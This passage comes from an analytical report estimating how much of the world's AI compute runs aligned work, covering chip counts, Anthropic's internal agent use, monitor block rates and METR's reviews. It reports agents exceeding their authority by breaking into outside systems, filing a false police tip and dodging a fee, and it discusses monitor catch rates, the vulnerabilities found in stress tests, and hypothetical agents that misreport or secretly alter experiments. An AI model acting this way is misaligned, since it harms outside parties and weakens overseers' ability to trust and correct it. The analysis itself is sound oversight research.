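| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

Anthropic's figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI is a competitor and had reasons to distort that number, and other evidence is mixed. At 1.4 GW, Anthropic would have had almost three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent as large. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap. The data centres give a firmer minimum. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

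SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two data centres that the company has described in detail. Epoch AI's documentation gives a central figure of 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the table's.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab involve more judgement, because Google and Meta also use AI chips for many other purposes. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were operating. Its finance chief has said that roughly half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46 percent of the operating chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Only the half-and-half split comes from Google, and DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third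 to two-thirds.

Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory uses about half of the company's operating chips, with a range of 33 to 80 percent. It acknowledges that this is "pretty rough".

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's operating compute if the total was 16 million, and 51 percent if it was 12 million. A longer installation delay would also shrink Google's and Meta's operating fleets, however, which lowers the second figure to about 47 percent. The upper ends of all five intervals add up to 8.8 million, or 55 percent of 16 million, but all five estimates are unlikely to be that much too low. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half.

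Their share may have risen during 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and that its spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling. Epoch AI also gives an illustration in which two developers together start with 20 percent of the world's compute. If their capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. In that case, an aligned-share estimate for 2025 would give these companies too little weight if applied to 2030.

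### The rest of the compute

If 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, about 10 million were not included in the five developers' estimates. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but its other figures allow a partial one.

| Use or user | Approximate H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| The five frontier developers | 6.1 million |
| Meta's recommender systems and other core business | 0.8 million |
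| Google's internal uses outside DeepMind | 0.7 million |
| OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its customers | up to 0.4 million |
| Chinese companies | 0.8 million |
| Everything else | about 7 million |

The first four rows use the central estimates above, and the Chinese figure is the 5 percent ownership share multiplied by 16 million. The last row is the remainder, so any error in the other rows also affects it.

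Recommender systems choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see online. Meta's are large models that train on thousands of chips and are built on the transformer, the design that also underlies chatbots. Meta has a strong financial reason to run them because its advertising business earns over $200 billion a year.

The remaining 7 million H100e include most of the computing that cloud companies rent to other customers. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers and people running open-weight language models among the likely users, along with systems for biology, robotics, and generating images and sound. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models, but outsiders don't know how much computing this takes. There are no published figures for dividing the 7 million among these uses.

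### A broad or a narrow denominator

The denominator can include all of this compute or only the compute used by general-purpose language models, which are what most people have in mind when they ask whether AI is aligned.

The narrow denominator is much less certain. Its minimum is about 6.5 million H100e, which combines the five developers' 6.1 million with the 0.4 million that Microsoft used for OpenAI's models. This minimum is slightly too high, because the developers' totals include some basic research and image or video models. The maximum is about 14.5 million, which excludes only the 1.5 million that Google and Meta used for other internal purposes. If half of the Chinese and unallocated compute ran language models, the narrow denominator would be about 10.5 million.

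| Denominator | Size (H100e) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 9 percent |
| All operating chips, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 11 percent |
| All operating chips, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 15 percent |
| Language models, if they use half of the unallocated and Chinese compute | 10.5 million | 17 percent |
| The five developers only | 6.1 million | 28 percent |

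The choice of base also changes how much a given amount of unaudited use matters. Suppose that 0.5 million H100e run unaudited, self-hosted language models. If we assume nothing about how those models behave, the range for the aligned share widens by 3 percentage points on the 16 million base and almost 5 points on the 10.5 million base.

Recommender systems have the opposite effect. If an estimator includes Google's and Meta's 1.5 million H100e of other internal use and treats it all as unaudited, the range widens by 9 points. An estimator could avoid this widening, and make AI look better understood, by using the narrow denominator, which leaves recommenders out. This is a reason to choose the denominator before calculating the result.

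Whether a recommender is aligned also depends on whose wishes count. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30 percent rise in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram. Meta wants that increase, but some viewers may wish they had spent the time differently. Evaluators' tests of chatbots and coding agents can't show whether recommenders are aligned, so an estimator who uses the broad denominator needs separate evidence about recommenders or has to let the aligned fraction of recommender compute range from zero to one.

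The narrow denominator is better for most purposes because it covers the kind of system that auditors have tested, but the broad one is easier to measure. Giving results for both would show how much the choice of denominator affects them.

### What chip counts leave out

Epoch AI's count covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. It excludes Nvidia's gaming cards and its chips for self-driving cars. It also excludes the processors in phones and laptops, because it covers only dedicated AI chips. It omits smaller Chinese designers and some newer or less common products, such as Amazon's Trainium3 and the AI chips that Meta designs for itself.

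These omissions probably matter little for the total but could matter more for particular categories. People can run open-weight models at home on gaming cards, so leaving those cards out understates self-hosted use, including use of models with their safeguards removed. It affects the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic much less, because they rent data centre chips.

Chip counts can also be too high. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, although sales have grown so fast that old chips make up only a small part of the stock.

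Idle time is a bigger problem, because the figures for developers describe the capacity available to them and Epoch AI doesn't model how much of it they use. Suppose two companies have 1 million H100e each, but one keeps its chips busy 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The first then does two-thirds of their combined computing. If 95 percent of the first company's work goes as people wish and 65 percent of the second's does, the aligned share is 80 percent when weighted by capacity and 85 percent when weighted by use. Correcting for this would require utilisation records from the companies.

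## Compute that AI developers use internally

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has given the most detailed public evidence of how much compute a frontier developer uses internally. In its October 2026 prospectus, which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, it reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Paying customers therefore accounted for at most 27 percent of that spending, and less if the $2.38 billion includes anything other than computing.

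Anthropic doesn't break down the rest, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free use of Claude accounts for up to $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If free use had cost nothing, the internal part would be $6.57 billion, or 73 percent.

| Compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
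|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44 percent) | $2.38 billion (27 percent) |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5 percent) | $0.64 billion (7 percent) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (51 percent) | $5.93 billion (66 percent) |

The internal share grew even as revenue rose 14-fold between the two periods. The cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. An estimator therefore can't assume that a developer with more customers devotes a larger share of its compute to them.

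These are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of compute. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all workloads and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Some of that compute costs much more than the rest, so if research ran mostly on the expensive part, it would use less than 66 percent of the compute.

The 66 percent estimate applies only to the first half of 2026, and the split may have changed since then. On 2 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes results for the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half. Anthropic had secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than it pays under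 multi-year agreements, and said that customers wanted more compute than it had. It may therefore have bought much of this capacity for customers. If it spent the full $5 billion that quarter and used all of the capacity for customers, they accounted for at least half of the quarter's compute and infrastructure cost.

The amounts are likely to grow, whatever the split. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that a further amendment on 10 November listed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, compared with about $40 billion for four quarters at the third quarter's rate.

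Only outside estimates are available for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) and $2 billion on inference. For 2025, it estimates a roughly even split. Customers' share of compute therefore seems to have risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic, though the figures come from different methods and cover different periods. Half of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 0.87 million H100e.

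Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI each belong to a larger company with other uses for AI chips, so a company-wide compute bill wouldn't show how much of their compute goes to customers.

### What the internal share contains

Developers use only part of their internal compute for internal deployment, and the rest to make new models. The two uses are hard to separate because modern training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well.

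| Purpose | What the chips do | Is a finished model at work? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Adjust the weights of a model intended for release | No, though the unfinished model attempts many tasks |
| Experiments | Test ideas, usually on smaller models | Mostly no |
| Synthetic data | Run a model that writes or filters training material | Yes |
| Evaluation | Run a model through tests, often with another model as judge | Often, but in staged situations |
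| Staff work | Run agents that write code, manage experiments and analyse results | Yes |

Anthropic hasn't published the split among these five purposes. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs of released models. That may be a poor guide to 2026, because agents did much less of the research in 2024.

Synthetic data and staff work belong in an aligned-share estimate because a model is doing a job that someone wants done. Pre-training does not, because the model is only learning to predict text and carries out nobody's instructions. Reinforcement learning and evaluation are harder to classify. A model that cheats in a training exercise may harm nobody, and the developer may be running the exercise to find and correct such behaviour. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 were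 still in development, so a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers. An estimate could include reinforcement learning and evaluation only when the model can reach real systems.

Another difficulty is that an agent can control far more compute than it runs on. Suppose an agent processes 20,000 tokens to write and launch an experiment that occupies 500 H100s for a day. If one H100 handles 500 tokens a second, the agent needs 40 seconds of one chip's time, while the experiment takes 12,000 chip-hours. If the agent secretly changed the experiment to make its result look better, all 12,000 chip-hours would be at best wasted, but an estimate that counts only the agent's inference would include just 40 seconds of misaligned compute.

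Internal deployment simplifies the question of whose wishes count, because the developer is both operator and user. But the public's wishes can still differ from the developer's. For example, an agent that speeds up work on a dangerous capability, as the developer asked, is aligned with the developer but perhaps not with the public.

### How much of the research Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It gives figures on how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs, how well people can oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute.

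The first of these figures, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

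For example, a program might feed data to a training run too slowly. At AL3, an engineer tells Claude which part to rewrite and checks each change. At AL4, the engineer asks Claude to make the program faster and reviews the result. At AL5, Claude notices the delay, fixes it and installs the new version before any engineer gets involved.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work (AL4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

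IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level.

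The main weakness is that Anthropic's own models both investigated the work and rated it. A separate evaluator can correct a careless reading, but not a mistake that both models tend to make. Work records may also leave out much of what people do. If an engineer spends an hour correcting an agent's code and then writes only "Claude fixed the bug" on Slack, both models could rate the task as led by Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method for comparing laboratories.

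The scale may also make the change since February look more sudden than it was. A task counts towards the 26 percent only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to AL4 by August.

The index doesn't measure compute either. Claude might lead the writing of thousands of small software tests, while people plan a training run that uses far more compute than all of those tests. An estimator who assigned 26 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute to Claude would be confusing the share of work Claude leads with the share of compute it uses.

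Other figures suggest heavy internal use. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's workforce at about 5,300 at the end of September, so there were almost six agents per employee. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code that month. All these numbers come from the company, which told investors that its internal use of Claude speeds up the development of later models. It therefore has a commercial reason to present that use as extensive.

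### Safety research in one July week

Anthropic also measured how much compute went to safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. Mint reports that safety research used about 6 percent of the compute for AI R&D, and about 12 percent of the compute for the part that Anthropic calls AI-driven AI R&D.

These percentages don't measure how much of the compute was aligned, because an agent can misreport its results while working on safety or do exactly what its user wants while working on an ordinary product. They are also an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers them conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on compute.

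One week may not be typical. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and all other R&D normally uses 54, so safety's share is 10 percent. If a large training run adds 40 units in the week of the measurement, the share falls to 6 percent even though safety research uses as much compute as before. Measurements over several months would show how much the share varies.

The two percentages limit how large AI-driven R&D could have been, if it is part of total R&D and Anthropic defined safety work the same way for both. If total R&D used 100 units of compute that week, 6 went to safety. AI-driven R&D can't have used 60 of those units, because 12 percent of 60 is 7.2, which is more than the whole company used for safety. It can have used at most 50 units, or about 57 allowing for rounding in the percentages.

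AI-driven R&D therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. If R&D took two-thirds of the company's total compute, as it did in the first half of the year, the limit is about a third of the total. The true amount could be much lower. For example, if only half of the safety compute was in the AI-driven part, that part used 25 units instead of 50. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counts only the compute used to run the agents or also the compute used by the experiments they launch.

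### Estimating the agents' compute

Another way to estimate how much compute internal deployment uses is to multiply Anthropic's 30,000 agents by the tokens each one processes, then divide by the tokens a chip can handle. Of these numbers, only the agent count has been reported.

If each agent processes 5 million tokens a day, counting the new text it reads and everything it writes, the agents together process 150 billion tokens a day, or about 1.7 million a second.

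The number of tokens a chip can process per second depends on the size of the model, because a language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses. If Claude uses 200 billion weights for each token, each token takes about 400 billion operations. Inference usually achieves only part of an H100's rated 1,979 trillion operations a second. At 10 percent of the rated speed, one H100 would process about 500 tokens a second, and the 30,000 agents would need about 3,500 H100e.

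Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, put its expected capacity for 2026 at more than 3.5 gigawatts. A reasonable guess for August is 2.5 gigawatts, or 2.1 million H100e at Epoch AI's ratio of about 850,000 H100e per gigawatt for Anthropic. The agents would be using less than 0.2 percent of that.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

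| Change to the assumptions | H100e needed | Share of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,500 | 0.2 percent |
| Each agent processes 0.5 million tokens a day | 350 | 0.02 percent |
| Other internal platforms run another 60,000 agents | 10,000 | 0.5 percent |
| Each agent processes 50 million tokens a day | 35,000 | 1.7 percent |
| Each H100e handles 50 tokens a second | 35,000 | 1.7 percent |
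| 50 million tokens a day and 50 tokens a second | 350,000 | 17 percent |
| All three upward changes together | 1 million | 50 percent |

The last row exceeds the limit of about one-third from the July measurements, so at least one of its assumptions is probably too high. The remaining rows still differ by a factor of a thousand.

Anthropic's count of agent decisions provides a rough check on the estimate of 5 million tokens per agent per day. The company analysed more than 1 billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August. If the 30,000 agents made 1 billion decisions between them, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. At 5 million tokens a day, each decision would use about 4,700 tokens, enough to read a medium-sized file and write a short change to it.

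But an agent on a long job may have a history of 100,000 tokens or more, which the model has to take into account at every step. Developers usually cache (store) the results of earlier processing so the model doesn't have to repeat it. If caching often failed and agents had to process 100,000 tokens for each decision, they would need about 20 times as much compute as in the table's first row.

### A check from list prices

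The amended prospectus allows a separate estimate based on money. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. This value first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

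Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, which suggests it had roughly 3,500 employees in April. If each cost $30,000 a month in pay and benefits, internal use in April was worth a little over $100 million.

The value in September depends on when the growth happened. If the 250-fold rise over eight months was steady, the value doubled every month and would have reached about $3.2 billion in September, five months after April. Serving paying customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. At the same ratio, September's internal use would have cost about $480 million, or 15 percent of the average monthly compute bill of $3.3 billion in the third quarter.

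If nearly all the growth came before April, and use then stayed level, internal use cost only about $15 million in September, or 0.5 percent of the bill. But then it would have cost just $400,000 in January, or about $150 for each of roughly 2,700 employees. That seems low for a company whose main product writes code. With steady growth, the January figure would be about $4,700 per employee. If growth was faster after April than before, internal use would be more than 15 percent of the September bill.

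This estimate is probably better than the one based on tokens, because it starts from a value that Anthropic calculated from its actual use. It still relies on a guess about salaries and assumes that internal use costs as much to run, per dollar of list price, as customers' use. Large customers may also pay less than list price, in which case internal use costs less than 15 cents per dollar of list price.

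The agent count also covers only one platform, while the value covers internal use across the company. According to Rai, Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. Staff in sales and operations use it too. Even so, 15 percent of Anthropic's compute would be about 90 times the amount in the first row of the table. Either the agents on that platform use far more compute than the starting assumptions allow, or most internal use happens elsewhere.

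For September 2026, any share from 0.5 percent to a third of Anthropic's compute is consistent with both the list-price figures and the July limit. A share between a few percent and 15 percent seems most plausible, but this is a judgement based on several assumptions.

The share was much smaller at the start of the year, and this conclusion depends less on guesswork. Even if internal use had taken up the whole compute bill in September, one 250th of that would be about $13 million. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter implies that it spent about $5.6 billion on compute in that quarter and $3.4 billion in the first quarter, which averages $1.1 billion a month for the first quarter. January's internal use was therefore at most about 1 percent of the bill, if running Claude cost about as much per dollar of list price in January as in September. If it cost twice as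 much in January, the limit would be about 2 percent.

Estimates for this category therefore depend heavily on the date. The best estimates of who uses the world's AI compute are for December 2025, when Anthropic's internal use of Claude was probably a very small part of its compute. Applying September's share to December's chip counts could overstate internal use by a factor of ten or more, and using January's share for late 2026 would understate it by a similar factor.

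## What outsiders can learn about how internal models behave

Outsiders could know how much compute internal deployment uses and still not know how much of that work goes as people wish. The most detailed public evidence on behaviour is the monitoring figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked more than 1 billion decisions by the company's research and engineering agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews agents' past actions. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

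Business Today adds that the after-the-fact review flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. The agents must therefore produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and a person sees one in every one to two million of them through this route. These totals are hard to reconcile with the count of decisions. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, so each transcript would contain only two to five decisions on average. Either most transcripts are very short, or the later review covers activity that the count of decisions leaves out.

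### Why a block rate is not a misalignment rate

If only one in 47,000 decisions were misaligned, Anthropic's internal use would be 99.998 percent aligned. But the monitor may block harmless actions and miss harmful ones.

Suppose agents make 47 million decisions and the monitor blocks 1,000, of which 600 were harmless and 400 went against the company's wishes. If the monitor caught half of all misaligned decisions, there were 800, or about one in 59,000. If it caught only one in 100, there were 40,000, or about one in 1,200, even though the block rate is the same.

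In general, let *d* be the fraction of decisions blocked, *p* the fraction of blocks that were justified, and *c* the fraction of misaligned decisions that the monitor caught. Then

misaligned fraction = *dp* / *c*

The reported figures include *d*, which is one in 47,000, but not *p* or *c*. Different invented values for *p* and *c* produce very different answers.

| Blocks that were justified (*p*) | Misaligned decisions caught (*c*) | Misaligned decisions |
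|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 1 in 47,000 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 1 in 47,000 |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 1 in 423,000 |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 5,200 |
| 90 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 in 52 |

The value of *c* depends on what counts as misaligned, so the last row is less far-fetched than it may look. A monitor designed to stop dangerous actions is unlikely to block an agent for writing the kind of overconfident summary that Redwood Research complained about. If such summaries count as misaligned work, the monitor could reliably stop dangerous actions and still catch almost none of the misaligned work.

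Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives error rates for a different Anthropic monitor, which looks for harmful conversations in customer traffic. The monitor reportedly finds 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, or 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Even a rate that low can produce mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, the monitor would flag 78 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. The 78 percent figure also measures agreement between two automated systems, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both miss.

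These error rates don't carry over to internal use. The after-the-fact review of Anthropic's agents flags at most 0.2 percent of transcripts, so it can't be wrongly flagging 1 percent of them.

A block rate also counts all decisions equally, whether a blocked agent tried to open a file it didn't need or to delete a month of training data. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per decision or per job. If 99.998 percent of decisions pass and blocks fall at random, an agent that makes 470 decisions in one job has about a 1 percent chance of being blocked at least once, so only about 99 percent of such jobs would finish without a block.

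### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has repeatedly seen internal evidence that Anthropic doesn't publish. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and read both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in both internal and external use. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR combined its own measurements of what the model could do with nonpublic material from Anthropic (METR, 2026).

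METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, but that is better than having only the company's word.

Anthropic published another risk report in August, and on 20 October METR reviewed its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

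A low risk of catastrophe is weak evidence about the aligned share. An agent that exaggerates its results in one job out of ten may pose almost no risk of catastrophe, even though a tenth of its jobs go against its user's wishes. A very high aligned share can also coexist with a serious sabotage risk, as with an agent that works perfectly in 9,999 jobs and sabotages a safety test in the next.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also compares companies. For this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the publication, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

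Stress tests give more direct evidence about the catch rate *c*. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood Research employee, which also found new vulnerabilities. The monitors at both companies can therefore miss things when someone tries to evade them, but these exercises don't measure how much the monitors miss in ordinary work, where most agents may not be trying to hide anything.

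On 5 November METR published the results of a longer investigation at Anthropic, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the speed of AI progress had roughly doubled in a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased, and that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. If staff move to each new model as it becomes available, a misalignment rate from an August audit may describe a model that does little of the work by November.

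Anthropic redacted much of that report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in response, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

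METR has some financial independence from the companies it reviews. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the block rate. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started.

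CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public without revealing what was redacted.

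Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of the August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The right to publish is as important as access for estimating how much compute is aligned, because AI use remains unaudited if the findings aren't published.

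In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and compares them with the large teams of examiners who work inside big banks. This is a good objection if the aim is to find every serious problem, but estimating how often agents go against the company's wishes takes far less work. If each of the six read 20 randomly chosen transcripts a day, they would read 600 in a working week. If 30 of those went against the company's wishes, the estimated rate would be 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The margin would be practically the same whether the agents had produced 1 million transcripts that week or 100 million.

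The six would need to choose the transcripts themselves. The 50 cases a week that Anthropic's monitoring sends to people can't serve as the sample, because the system selects cases that look serious. Reviewers would also need to see enough of the surrounding work to recognise a false claim. Random samples are poor at catching rare events. A fault that occurs in one transcript out of 47,000 would appear in only about one weekly sample in 80, so evaluators would still need targeted searches for the worst behaviour.

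Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. CNA reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on.

In early December 2026, the arrangement with METR was less than two months old, and OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors were a few weeks old. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report from the embedded team, and McCandlish describes the investigation of Anthropic's speed as separate work that began much earlier. Neither company's evaluators appear to have published an aligned rate for internal use.

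### How late outsiders learn of incidents

During 2026, agents at more than one developer exceeded their authority in tests and reached other organisations' real systems. Lupa.cz's *I Anthropicu omylem "utekly" AI modely na internet a hackly několik firem* reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past tests and found three cases it had not known about, in which its models had entered other companies' systems. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* adds that the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident, and that Anthropic plans to work with METR while reviewing these events.

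A less serious set of cases shows the delay more precisely. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a Claude model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the police system treated as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay unacceptable. In another case from the same disclosure, a model in ordinary internal use by a company researcher queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

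Both actions reached live websites, so a count of blocked decisions would not include them. They also became public late. A count of known incidents at the end of August would not have included the police tip, and the count for any recent month may still be incomplete.

More incidents are likely to become public. In September OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* says OpenAI disclosed six incidents at once. Such reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but like other incident counts, they don't give a failure rate.

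### What the law requires

Most of what outsiders know about how internal models behave comes from companies that chose to release it. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have started to require some disclosure.

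*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws as they stood in January 2026 and finds three gaps: it is often unclear whether a law covers internal use, assessments happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing, and regulators know much less than developers. The comparison does not cover Illinois's SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
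|---|---|---|---|
| When internal use is covered | Risk review before "extensive" internal use | Same | Probably when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Routine reports | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Same | General safety framework, plus a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same cases | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

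California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions. The duty to review the risks of internal use begins when that use becomes "extensive", but neither law defines the term. If a developer let 20 researchers try a new model for a week, then 200 for a month, then the whole staff, the developer would decide when the duty began. Both laws require full public reports only when a developer makes a model available to someone else.

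The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which can be read to include internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify. The Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Its Measure 7.1 comes closest to providing the information needed to estimate the aligned share of AI compute, because it requires developers to describe a model's past and expected uses, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. This description is part of the detailed Model Report that a developer must provide when it places a model on the market.

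It is uncertain whether a purely internal model ever triggers that duty. Kwon and Casper note that the Act's Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They also say that regulators will mainly see the general framework for internal-only systems. These two claims can't both be fully right unless the recital carries little weight in practice, and these boundaries remain untested.

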